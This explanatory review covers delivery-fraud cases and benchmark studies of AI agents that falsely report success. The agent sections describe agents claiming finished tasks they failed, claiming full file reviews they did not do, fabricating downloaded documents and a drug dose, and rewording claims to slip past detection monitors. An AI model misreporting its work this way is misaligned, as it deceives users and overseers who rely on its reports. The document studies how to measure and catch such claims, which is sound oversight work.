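All these proofs identify a courier's account, which may belong to someone else. CBS News' June 2026 investigation *Who's really at your door?* found food-delivery drivers in California using rented or stolen accounts to avoid background checks. Reporters found accounts for rent or sale on Facebook Marketplace and Instagram, according to a summary in The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* had already described the same trade in Uber, DoorDash and Deliveroo accounts in Facebook groups. Uber and DoorDash prohibit account sharing (Fortune, 2025).

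Renting an account weakens the penalty for faking a delivery, though many renters probably deliver every order. If a ban costs an account's owner $500 in future earnings but a renter can find another account for $50, a 10% chance of a ban costs the owner $50 on average and the renter $5. Hobart suspected that the Austin courier was using a stolen account. If so, DoorDash's ban may have hurt the account's owner more than the person who faked the photograph.

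DoorDash checks a new courier's identity document against a selfie and requires a background check, according to ABC News' *DoorDash steps up driver ID checks after traffic safety complaints*. It also looks for unusual logins and makes users it finds suspicious verify their identity again before making more deliveries. An account's owner can take a selfie before the shift and then hand over the phone, but an unexpected check mid-shift would require the owner to be nearby.

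### Orders that DoorDash paid for hundreds of times

Between November 2020 and February 2021, five people caused DoorDash to pay more than $2.5 million for deliveries that never took place. This was the largest fraud among these cases, and it involved neither a fake photograph nor a stolen code. All five people pleaded guilty, so the facts are much better established than those of the viral posts.

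The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Delivery Driver Pleads Guilty To Defrauding San Francisco Food Delivery Company* (2025) describes how Sayee Chaitanya Reddy Devagiri, then a DoorDash driver, placed expensive orders from customer accounts. He used an employee's credentials to reassign the orders in DoorDash's software to driver accounts that he and others controlled. Those accounts reported the orders as delivered, and he manipulated the system so that DoorDash paid for the deliveries. He then changed each order's status from "delivered" back to "in process" and reassigned it to repeat the process. Each cycle usually took less than five minutes, and the group repeated it hundreds of times for many of the orders.

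Counterparty confirmation works only if the counterparty is a different person with different interests. A PIN would not have stopped the group described in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Members Of Conspiracy To Steal More Than $2.5 Million From DoorDash Sentenced*, because the group had created the customer accounts as well as the driver accounts and would have received the codes itself.

A state check of the order's status would have failed too, because the group could write whatever status it needed. The database was independent evidence about ordinary couriers, who could only add their own reports to it, but not about anyone with the employee's credentials. A support agent that can mark its own ticket as "resolved" is in a similar position on a smaller scale.

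Two fairly simple controls might have exposed the fraud much sooner. An uneditable log of every status change would have shown the same order marked as delivered hundreds of times. A rule that DoorDash pays only once per order would have blocked the repeat payments. Both controls would have to be protected from anyone using the credentials that can reassign orders, or the group could have changed them as well. DoorDash could also have checked its records against an outside source, such as a shop's record of handing over the goods.

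The courts sentenced four of the five to prison terms of 12 to 25 months and the fifth to time already served. The last sentencing was in February 2026, five years after the fraud ended.

### False claims by customers

Customers can also have a motive to lie, since a complaint may bring a refund. *How An L.A. Deep-dish Pizzeria Beat An AI Photo Scam* (Goldstein, 2026) describes a DoorDash customer who used a fake AI photograph of a burnt pizza to get a free one from Masa of Echo Park, a restaurant in Los Angeles. The photograph was less plausible than one of a thin pizza would have been, because a deep-dish pizza is about two inches tall and covered in wet tomato sauce, which makes it very hard to burn.

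Other customers may deny that the food came at all. Daily Dot's *You Lied So You Didn't Have to Pay for Your Food* (2026) describes a September 2026 video in which a DoorDash driver confronts an employee of CVS, a US pharmacy chain, and accuses her of falsely reporting an order as undelivered. The accusation may be true, but the video of their argument does not establish what happened to the order.

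A platform therefore can't treat either a customer's complaint or a courier's photograph as proof of what happened. Suppose that couriers fail to deliver 10 of 1,000 orders and all 10 customers complain, while 10 of the other 990 customers falsely complain that nothing came. Half of the 20 complaints are true. If couriers submitted photographs for all the delivered orders and six of the undelivered ones, a policy of refusing refunds whenever there is a photograph would reject all 10 false complaints, but also six true ones.

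A record of past disputes can help separate the two groups. If a courier has disputes with many unrelated customers, the courier is more likely to be the source of the problem, and the same is true of a customer who has disputes with many couriers. Rented and fictitious accounts weaken this evidence because the same person can start again under another name.

### Comparing the proofs

None of these cases compares two kinds of proof on similar orders, so they can't show which kind works best. Uber's page recommends proofs for different goods but gives no failure rates. A platform could compare photographs and PINs fairly by randomly assigning one or the other to similar orders, then telephoning a sample of customers from each group. It would need to count the false deliveries each method accepted and the genuine ones it blocked or delayed. The table's last column rates only the evidence that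 each failure occurs, not how common it is.

| Method | What it can prove | Known failure | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | A parcel was at a place | AI-generated image; courier takes the food after a genuine photograph | The company confirmed the false image; the clip of the theft is unverified |
| Signature | Someone signed | Courier signs for the customer; signature is unclear | Weak: a vendor's list of disputes and reasoning |
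| Identity document | The courier saw a named person's document | Forged or copied image | Reasoning only |
| Barcode scan | A scanner read the label at a certain time | Scan of a photographed barcode; swapped contents | Strong for photographed barcodes, from postal audits; individual cases for swapped contents |
| Customer's code | Someone with the code shared it | Customer shares it before receiving or checking the goods | Moderate for unchecked goods, from a company statement; weak for codes obtained in advance, from an expert's account |
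| Locker deposit | A compartment opened and closed after a scan | Empty compartment | Reasoning only |
| Courier's account | Someone used an approved account | Rented or stolen account | Moderate: investigations by journalists and a watchdog, without a rate |
| Order record | Someone with access entered a status | Insider access used to reset and reassign orders | Strong: five guilty pleas |
| Customer's complaint | The customer says something went wrong | AI-altered photograph; false claim of non-delivery | One press report of an altered photograph; the non-delivery case is only an allegation |

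## Benchmark experiments on false success claims and on who catches them

Unlike case reports, experiments on software agents can measure how often false claims occur. Researchers run agents on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and compare each agent's claim with the recorded outcome. They can also use these records to test what could have caught the false claims.

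### False success in simulated service calls

Advani used 9,876 trajectories from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent takes service calls from simulated customers of an airline, shop or telecom company. After each call, software checks whether the final state matches the one the task required. The agents ran on eight models from around the start of 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

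The agents failed 1,730 of the calls. Advani sorted these failures by searching the agent's last message for two lists of phrases, one of completion claims, such as "successfully" or "all set", and one of admissions, questions and handovers, such as "I cannot" or "shall I proceed". A message that matched only the first list counted as a false success, one that matched only the second counted as an honest failure, and all others counted as ambiguous.

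| Type of call | Calls | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

Elsewhere Advani gives the retail figure as 48%. In a sample of 200 failures from the two clear groups, human labels agreed with the phrase lists 91.5% of the time. The ambiguous cases are a larger source of possible error, since the retail rate would be 71% if all of them were false successes. The phrase lists also don't identify which action a message refers to. An agent that truthfully reports a refund but has also cancelled the wrong order would count as a false success, because the final state is wrong.

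These percentages are shares of failed calls, but a principal who reads a claim of success needs to know what share of such claims are false. The airline and retail agents produced about 600 false successes and 4,538 true ones, so about 12% of their claims were false if every true success also ended with a claim.

The models differed widely. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview's, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In its false successes, Qwen3 tended to reason that the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had. Long reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that a model checks its work, but results from one model don't establish how reasoning affects false claims in general.

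### Why telecom calls had few false claims

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state, whereas in the airline and retail tasks only the agent can change anything. Advani found only 15 false successes among the 442 telecom failures. One plausible reason is that a customer who can see that the phone still has no signal will object before the agent closes the call.

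The contrast doesn't prove this, as Advani acknowledges. Telecom was the only domain where the customer could check the result, but it also differs from the others in other ways. The agents failed 11% of telecom calls and 22% of the rest, so the kinds of failure may have differed too. Telecom problems may also lead more often to a transfer to a human, which the phrase lists count as an honest failure. A better test would run the same tasks twice, with and without a customer who can check the result.

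### Older agents that wrote their own status

Advani's second set comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. An agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Separate tests check what changed in the apps. The public results cover 8,190 runs by GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder. These models are much older than those in the service calls.

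Advani left out the two agent designs that never write "fail", as well as all runs without a status. Of the remaining 1,879 failures, 1,425 (75.8%) ended with "success". The other two designs also had 1,042 runs that stopped without a status. If all of these failed too, the share of false successes among failures drops to 49%.

But the same two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times in total, so about 71% of their claims were false, whereas most claims in the airline and retail calls were true. The models, tasks and agent designs all differ between the two sets, so the comparison does not measure progress.

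False successes made up 88% of failures on the easiest tasks, the highest rate, and 70% on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. Many of these false claims seem to come from agents that stopped early, and a firm could look for early stopping without understanding the task.

### How well judge models detect false success

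Many firms monitor agents with a judge model because it can read any trajectory and needs no task-specific code. Researchers usually evaluate such detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If a detector gives every run a suspicion score, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rate true successes as more suspicious than false ones.

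AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, so scores can be compared across test sets with different proportions of them. For the same reason, a firm can't tell from AUROC how many of its alarms will be correct.

Advani gave about 300 service-call trajectories to five judge models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each model classified whether the agent had completed the task and output a confidence level. Advani tried five prompts, including a checklist, a turn-by-turn review and a version without the agent's last message. Three of the judges also received the full task specification, which the agents had not been given. The highest score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the agent's last message.

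The judges seem to have trusted confident wording. Advani compared failed calls that the agent ended by claiming success with failed calls that it ended by admitting failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges gave the calls with admissions failure scores that were 0.27 to 0.36 higher. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because removing the last message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's result only from 0.58 to 0.64 and barely changed Llama 3.3's. The judges may also have found it hard to compare a long series of tool calls with what the customer needed.

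Judges with less evidence can raise false alarms instead. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a judge that saw only the customer's goal and the agent's final answer. The judge's false-alarm rate was 33%, even though the prompt told it not to treat a claim it couldn't verify as evidence of failure.

Advani's five judges date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better. A judge that runs its own checks may also do better than one that only reads. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that extracts claims from a finished run, works out what would have to be true for them to hold, and runs tests. On 445 programming and system-administration runs, this system was more accurate than the strongest ordinary judge in the comparison.

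### Word counts that outperform judges

Advani's own detector is much simpler than a language model. It counts words and pairs of words in a trajectory, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and learns from labelled examples which ones go with false success. On service-call tasks not in its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.83, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

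This result could be circular, because Advani used phrases in the last message to label the failures. However, a classifier trained on everything except the last message did almost as well as one trained only on that message, and hiding the 30 most important words and phrases made almost no difference. The rest of the conversation must therefore contain useful evidence.

Advani also compared the two methods as filters for human review. When each flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. About 50% of the classifier's flags are correct, compared with 58% of the judge's, but these two figures aren't directly comparable because false successes made up almost half of the judge's test set and only about 7% of the classifier's. If the judge's test set had the same share of false successes as the classifier's, only about 10%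 of the judge's flags would be correct.

On AppWorld, the classifier used the sequence of app calls and scored 0.95, while the best judge scored 0.54. These figures are of limited use because Advani's AppWorld set contains only failures. The detectors had to separate false claims of success from failures the agent reported, which the agent's own status field already does perfectly. The test did not cover the harder and more useful task of separating false claims of success from true ones.

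The test is also unfair to the judges, because Advani asked them whether the agent had completed its task, and no agent in this set had. A perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

The classifier performs much worse on calls about a subject it wasn't trained on. When Advani trained it on airline calls and tested it on retail calls, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought it back to 0.83. A firm would need some calls with known outcomes before it could use the method. It would probably need new ones as its agents change, since a classifier trained on 2024 agents scored only about 0.7 on newer agents.

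Surface patterns are also easy to change. Phrases such as "has been" and "refund of" are among the classifier's most important features, and an agent can avoid them without doing any more work. Training an agent against the classifier could therefore teach it to word its false claims differently instead of finishing its tasks.

Advani ran a small test of this weakness by having GPT-4o rewrite the last message of 50 honest failures as a confident claim of success. The classifier rated 10 of the 50 as probable false successes. Advani counts these 10 as errors caused by the rewriting, but the rewriting had made all 50 runs false successes, so the 40 that the classifier failed to flag are more worrying. Two judge models changed their verdicts in about a quarter of the cases, and these changes were clearly mistakes.

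### Agents that claim to have read every file

Checking the final state doesn't work well for a task such as reviewing documents, where the result is a written opinion. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) instead compared agents' claims with the files they had opened.

The agents had five review jobs, including a security audit of 100 code files and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. All the jobs were feasible, all the tools worked, and the files fitted within the amount of text each of the main models could process at once. The prompts included a request to describe the scope of the review. Eight commercial models ran in their makers' own harnesses, and four models with downloadable weights ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

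Software counted a file as read if any line unique to that file appeared in a tool result, so an agent could get credit for a file after a brief keyword search. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. A judge model sorted the reports from these runs by whether they admitted that the review was incomplete, failed to mention it, or falsely claimed a complete review. The table gives the results for five of the models and for all twelve.

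| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falls into either of the last two columns. By this definition, 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. About 55% of all runs produced a misleading report.

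In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. Other reports were subtler, such as GPT-5.6-terra's true statement that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" when it had not opened 85 of them. How serious such an omission is depends on what the user expected, so the rate of false claims is firmer evidence than the combined figure.

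The researchers also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. Some defects were harder to find than others and the five jobs had different mixes of outcomes, so these pooled figures don't isolate the effect of unread files.

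In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of the work. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 without subagents to 195 of 600 with them, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%. They conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty. Users were still better off overall, because the share of all reviews that were both incomplete and misleadingly reported fell from 46% to about 31%.

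The judge model in this study had an easier task than Advani's judges, because software had already identified which files the agent had opened and the judge only had to decide what the report claimed about them. When the researchers repeated each judgement eight times, all eight agreed in 91% of cases. The judge was therefore consistent, but not necessarily right. Even so, giving a judge measured facts is probably safer than asking it to reconstruct them from a long trajectory.

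The rates apply to demanding reviews, and an agent with three files to read may well behave better. Smyth and colleagues developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

### Tasks that agents cannot complete

Another way to study false claims is to give agents tasks that are certain to fail. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, wrote 200 such tasks and gave them to 11 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The tasks are ordinary user requests that never encourage the agent to lie. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer disclosed the problem.

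| Obstacle | Response that counts as deceptive | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading files is broken | Answers without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
| The file lacks the necessary information | Answers as if the file contained it | 76.4% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Uses the similar file without disclosing it | 53.6% |
| There is no download tool | Does not report the failed download | 72.1% |
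| The requested document does not exist online | Does not report that it is missing | 60.7% |

In 45% of cases where the document did not exist, agents wrote a fake one and saved it as if they had downloaded it. An agent did not count as deceptive if its answer or the file gave any hint that the content was made up. GPT-5 often wrote fake files but always labelled them as made up, so its fabrication rate in this setting was zero. It was less honest about a missing download tool, which it did not report in 72.5% of cases.

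The trajectories suggest that many of these answers were not simple misreadings. In one medical task, the agent's log showed that it had found no dose for the blood thinner Xarelto, but the agent still gave a specific dose. A user who saw only the answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, the rate of undisclosed failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one model, from 95% to 72.5% for another and from 87.5% to 52.5% for the third. A strict format raises h in the faking inequality, much as the missing scanner code did at the Postal Service, because an agent that admits failure also breaks the format.

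Explicit instructions not to guess and to report problems also reduced the three models' deception rates, from 64–83% to 25–50%. Removing the follow-up task after a download made agents more likely to report that the download had failed, but it did not make them less likely to fabricate the file.

For the conference version, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a dedicated tool for reporting failure. When the file reader was broken, undisclosed failures fell from 92.5% to 25%. When the file was readable but irrelevant, they fell only from 90% to 67.5%. One likely reason is that a broken tool returns an error message, whereas an agent has to recognise for itself that a file doesn't answer the question. A tool for reporting failure is easy to add and clearly worth having, but agents' work still needs to be checked.

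Since every task was impossible, these rates don't measure how often agents make false claims in ordinary work, where most tasks can be finished. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested.

### Detecting false reports from a model's internal activity

Xu and colleagues built MCAIR, which analyzes numbers inside the model, whereas the detectors described so far analyze what an agent wrote or did. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or word fragment as a list of numbers (5,120 in Qwen3-14B). Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can record these lists.

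MCAIR takes the list for the last piece of input at each step of a task. It joins three of these into one longer list z: the first step, which reflects the original request, a weighted average of the last few steps, and the current step. A probe, which is a small statistical model, then calculates

risk = σ(w · z + b)

where w and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A high risk means that the agent's report is likely to overstate what it did.

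To train and test the probe, Xu and colleagues collected 3,210 runs from three fairly small models: Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. They adapted the impossible tasks from Guo and colleagues and added solvable ones. People labelled the reports on the impossible tasks. The collection contains 940 false reports, 839 honest failures and 1,431 genuine successes.

On held-out tasks, the probe's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93, depending on the model. The best judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 0.83 to 0.84, well above Advani's judges. The difference probably arises because a broken tool or an irrelevant file leaves visible evidence in the trajectory, while a service agent that changes the wrong booking may leave no error message.

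Some of the probe's success may come from recognising impossible tasks rather than false reports. Every false report came from an impossible task, while 63% of faithful reports came from solvable ones. A probe that detected only whether the agent was stuck would therefore get many comparisons right. Testing the actual probe on impossible tasks alone would show how well it separates false reports from honest reports of failure.

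### Correcting the report before the user sees it

MCAIR can also intervene during the task. When the risk exceeds 0.5, the harness replaces the agent's next instruction with a request to audit its own work. The agent has to check whether it obtained the required evidence, which tools failed and whether it used a substitute source. A similar audit can make the agent revise its final report. Limits on the number of audits prevent endless repetition.

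Xu and colleagues tested the corrections on Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B with three different prompts. The table shows the percentage of false reports.

| Model | Prompt | Without MCAIR | With MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Urges the agent not to give up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Asks for honest reports of failure | 33.1% | 9.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | Urges the agent not to give up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
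| Gemma3-12B | Neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | Asks for honest reports of failure | 37.7% | 14.0% |

The average reduction was 40.6 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, a few sentences asking for honesty, with no probe, achieved about the same reduction relative to the neutral prompt, and combining the two methods worked best. The honesty prompt makes sense as a first step because it takes almost no effort and can be used with any model.

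The correction test used only impossible tasks, where admitting failure is always right. On solvable tasks, an audit might make an agent give up too early or retract a true claim that it had finished. This could be common, because about a quarter of the probe's alarms on the mixed set were false. Xu and colleagues also did not test an agent that audits every report, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on the probe.

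The corrections sometimes failed even when the probe was right. In one run, the agent could not obtain a document about the human genome and used another with a similar title instead. The probe raised repeated alarms and the agent went through several audits, but its final report still presented the work as complete.

The probe also transfers poorly to some new kinds of task. When Xu and colleagues left web research out of the training data, the AUROC for Qwen3-8B on such tasks was 0.50, no better than chance. A few labelled examples of each type raised it to 0.84. Each model needs its own probe, and a company that uses a model through a commercial service usually can't see the internal numbers. The researchers also didn't test the probe on a model trained to evade it. Such training could undermine both the probe and word counts.

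### Why the rates are not interchangeable

Claude Opus 5's results depended heavily on the test. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, 59% of its incomplete reviews had misleading reports, the lowest rate of the twelve models. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found no deceptive reports among the model's runs with a clear verdict. They put agents under pressure during everyday tasks, for example by threatening to replace them or limiting how often they could query an app.

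In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. One version of each task was neutral, and the other added a reason or an opportunity to deceive. Claude Opus 5 behaved deceptively in 9% of the neutral tasks that involved reporting on tools and 58% of the neutral long-running ones. GPT-5.6-sol did so in about 2% of each. The order was reversed in the file reviews, where 95% of GPT-5.6-sol's incomplete reviews had misleading reports. A ranking from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to which model will report honestly on another kind of work.

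The studies count different things as false, and they divide by different totals.

| Study | What counts as false | Rate is a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, airline and retail | The last message claims completion but the final state is wrong | Failed calls | 45–48% |
| Advani, AppWorld | The agent writes "success" but the tests fail | Failures with a status | 75.8% |
| Smyth and colleagues | The report claims a complete review or leaves a gap undisclosed | Reviews with an unread file | 80.4% |
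| Guo and colleagues, broken file reader | The agent answers without disclosing the failure | Impossible tasks | 62.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, neutral prompt without MCAIR | The report claims or implies completion | Impossible tasks | 58% and 74% |
| *DecepEval*, neutral tasks | The agent makes a false or misleading statement or takes a misleading action | All runs | 2–58%, by model and type of task |

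The choice of total can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an agent fails 100 of 1,000 tasks and claims success on 50 of the failures and on everything it finishes. False successes then make up 50% of its failures and 5.3% of its success claims. A second agent fails only 20 of the same tasks and claims success on 15 of them and on everything it finishes. False successes make up 75% of its failures but only 1.5% of its success claims. The share of claims that are false is more useful to a firm deciding whether to trust a claim, while the share of failures reported as successes is more useful to a developer studying how an agent handles failure.

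The studies also differ on whether the work itself has to be wrong. Advani requires this, but Xu and colleagues and Smyth and colleagues do not. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that could not forward a return label, so it wrote its own label file and sent that instead. Judged on task completion alone, this agent scored higher than one that admitted the problem.

Few results are available for the newest models. Zhang and colleagues found few deceptive reports from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Of the nine models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most. In one run it used up its quota of queries, deleted no emails and reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. A low rate in these tests may not carry over to long reviews or physical tasks. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate robots, agents claimed success at the end of 71% to 82% of failed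 attempts. Status reports can also be wrong before a task ends. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave status markers before they were due.

*sudo L7* (2026) tests newer models on difficult software jobs. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, passing 52% of its attempts. In one failed attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 began its report by saying it had fixed the labelling of fraud cases, although known labelling errors remained. The public leaderboard gives only one pass rate per model, which doesn't separate false claims from other reasons for failing. Publishing each attempt's final report alongside its score would let other researchers calculate how often these models claim success after failing.

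## Experiments on checks that read the system instead of the report

Researchers could measure false claims in simulated service calls because the benchmarks check the outcome without relying on the agent's account. A company can use the same kind of check on real work, but someone has to define "done" precisely enough for software to test, and agents can sometimes meet that definition without doing the job.

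### Checking a refund, a file and a code change

Suppose a passenger asks for a refund of $686, as in Advani's example. Before the agent starts, the harness saves a copy of the payment ledger, L. When the agent claims to have finished, a separate program with its own read-only access copies the ledger again, as L′, and compares the two. The refund passes if

L′ = L ∪ {r}

where r is a new row that records a processed refund of $686 to the card that paid for the ticket. In other words, the ledger must have gained exactly one row, with the right amount and recipient, and every old row must still be there unchanged.

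| What the agent did | Change in the ledger | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a refund but issued none | None | No |
| Refunded $68.60 | One row, wrong amount | No |
| Refunded $686 to another card | One row, wrong recipient | No |
| Tried again after a slow response and refunded twice | Two rows | No |
| Refunded correctly but also cancelled another booking | One correct row | Yes |

The ledger comparison misses the cancelled booking, so the program should compare the bookings too. In a benchmark it can compare the whole database, because only the agent and the simulated customer can change anything. Other customers' transactions constantly add rows to a real airline's ledger, so the airline would have to restrict the comparison to this passenger's account and changes made with the agent's credentials. The airline should also check with the bank, because a row marked "processed" doesn't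 prove the money arrived.

Comparing a database with a single expected result can reject good work. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes this problem in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. In some tasks, the database comparison penalised a legitimate alternative solution because it changed the data, even though the benchmark's written criteria accepted it. Testing specific facts is more flexible. For example, one tau2-bench telecom task required a connection speed of at least 200 megabits per second, and the agent declared the task done when the speed was 27.5.

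A program can compute a hash of every file before and after the agent works. A hash is a short code that changes if the file's contents change, so comparing hashes shows which files the agent altered, but not whether the requested file contains what it should. The agents that saved invented documents in place of failed downloads would have passed a test for whether the file exists. A better check would examine the contents, for example by comparing a spreadsheet's totals with the source data.

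Checking a code change usually means running tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass once the agent has fixed the problem. Others, called regression tests, pass before the change and should still pass afterwards. Regression tests serve the same purpose as the rule that nothing else in the ledger may change, but they cover only behaviour that somebody wrote a test for.

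### How well agents report their progress

Many agent frameworks use a signal from the model to help decide whether a task should continue. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* tested how reliable such signals are in tau2-bench's telecom calls. It added a requirement that the agent end every message to the customer with a tag for the current stage: gathering information, ready to act, something changed but not finished, or nothing left to do. Software found the true stage by replaying the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the system and reading that copy's state.

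Of the eleven models that ran all the telecom tasks, seven included the tag in at least 93% of the messages that needed one. The other four included it in at most about 10%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the right stage in more than 90% of messages before acting and nearly 90% after finishing, but in only 6% to 12% of the messages in between. Most wrong tags in the middle of a task named a stage that had already passed, and the rest claimed completion too soon.

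GPT-6 Astra made different errors. It wrapped its tags in a data format that the researchers' strict software rejected, so it scored zero. With the wrapper removed, its tags were always right mid-task but only 48% of the time after the task was complete, and the wrong ones all gave an earlier stage. Astra and two other models with this pattern nearly always reported the work as unfinished until the customer signalled that the problem was solved. That may be sensible caution, but a harness that relies on the model's report would keep a finished task open.

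Agents' reports also changed when the state of the task stayed the same. In scripted conversations with one step remaining, the researchers removed the agent's tool for that step and assigned the step to another system. Across nine models, the rate of false completion reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. Some models may have meant only that they had nothing left to do, but a harness that stops on "completed" would still leave the customer's task unfinished.

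Asking the agent again did not correct a false completion report. In a separate test with six models, the researchers asked the same question of agents that had reported unfinished work as completed, and all 820 answers repeated the claim. Follow-up questions worked much better when an agent had only forgotten the tag.

### When a missing report ends the task

The researchers then let different signals control the task. Eight models each ran 12 scripted two-step tasks six times under each of four configurations, for a total of 576 runs per configuration. Software checked whether the final state showed both steps complete. A run "stalled" if the agent handed the conversation back to a simulated user who had nothing to add.

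| What controlled the task | Tasks completed | Ended by a missing marker | Ended by a false completion report | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's progress marker | 40.8% | 22.7% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| Whether the agent's message included a tool call | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 45.5% |
| The harness's own events | 40.8% | 0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| The harness's own events, with permission to use default values | 81.1% | 0% | 0% | 18.6% |

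The harness's own events are its records of the steps the agent has validly carried out. While a step was outstanding, the harness prompted the agent to continue. In the last configuration, the prompt also allowed the agent to fill in missing details with default values. This change alone doubled the completion rate, so knowing that a task is unfinished helps only if the agent also gets what it needs to finish.

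The 81.1% result is the fairer comparison with the two signals from the agent, because the users in those configurations also gave permission to use default values. But *The Unreliable Progress Bar* warns against attributing the whole difference to the source of the signal, because the harness configurations also changed who prompted the agent to continue. Only the marker configuration included instructions for reporting progress, which could have affected the agent's work, so the 13-point gap between the first two rows is a difference between whole configurations. The gap also varied widely across models. Seven did better without the marker, and one did worse by 25 points.

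The marker rule was also unusually harsh because it ended a run at the first missing marker, without giving the model a chance to correct it. Two models accounted for 110 of the 131 runs that ended this way. A reminder to include the marker might have allowed some of these runs to continue.

A replay of 336 recorded runs gives a cleaner comparison, since the agents' behaviour was the same under both rules. Under the marker rule, 114 runs ended correctly, 62 were cut short because a marker was missing, and eight stopped on a false completion report. Using the harness's record instead raised correct endings to 164. This supports letting software, rather than the agent, decide when to stop if the software can read the true state, though more than half of the runs still did not finish correctly.

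### Flawed tests in coding benchmarks

Tests can have flaws even after experts have screened them. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review SWE-bench and select 500 problems with fair tests, a set called SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138.

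In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function by a name that the problem description didn't mention, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. One description mentioned a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

The auditors chose problems that a strong model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. They found flaws in 82 problems, about 16% of the 500, and the unaudited ones may contain more. Most of the errors the audit describes are false rejections, in which a correct solution fails the test. These errors don't directly let unfinished work pass, but they give an agent a reason to look for a way around the test.

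Models can also learn the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning referred to the later software release that introduced the parameter the tests required. Hiding a test from an agent offers less protection if the model has already learned what the test checks for.

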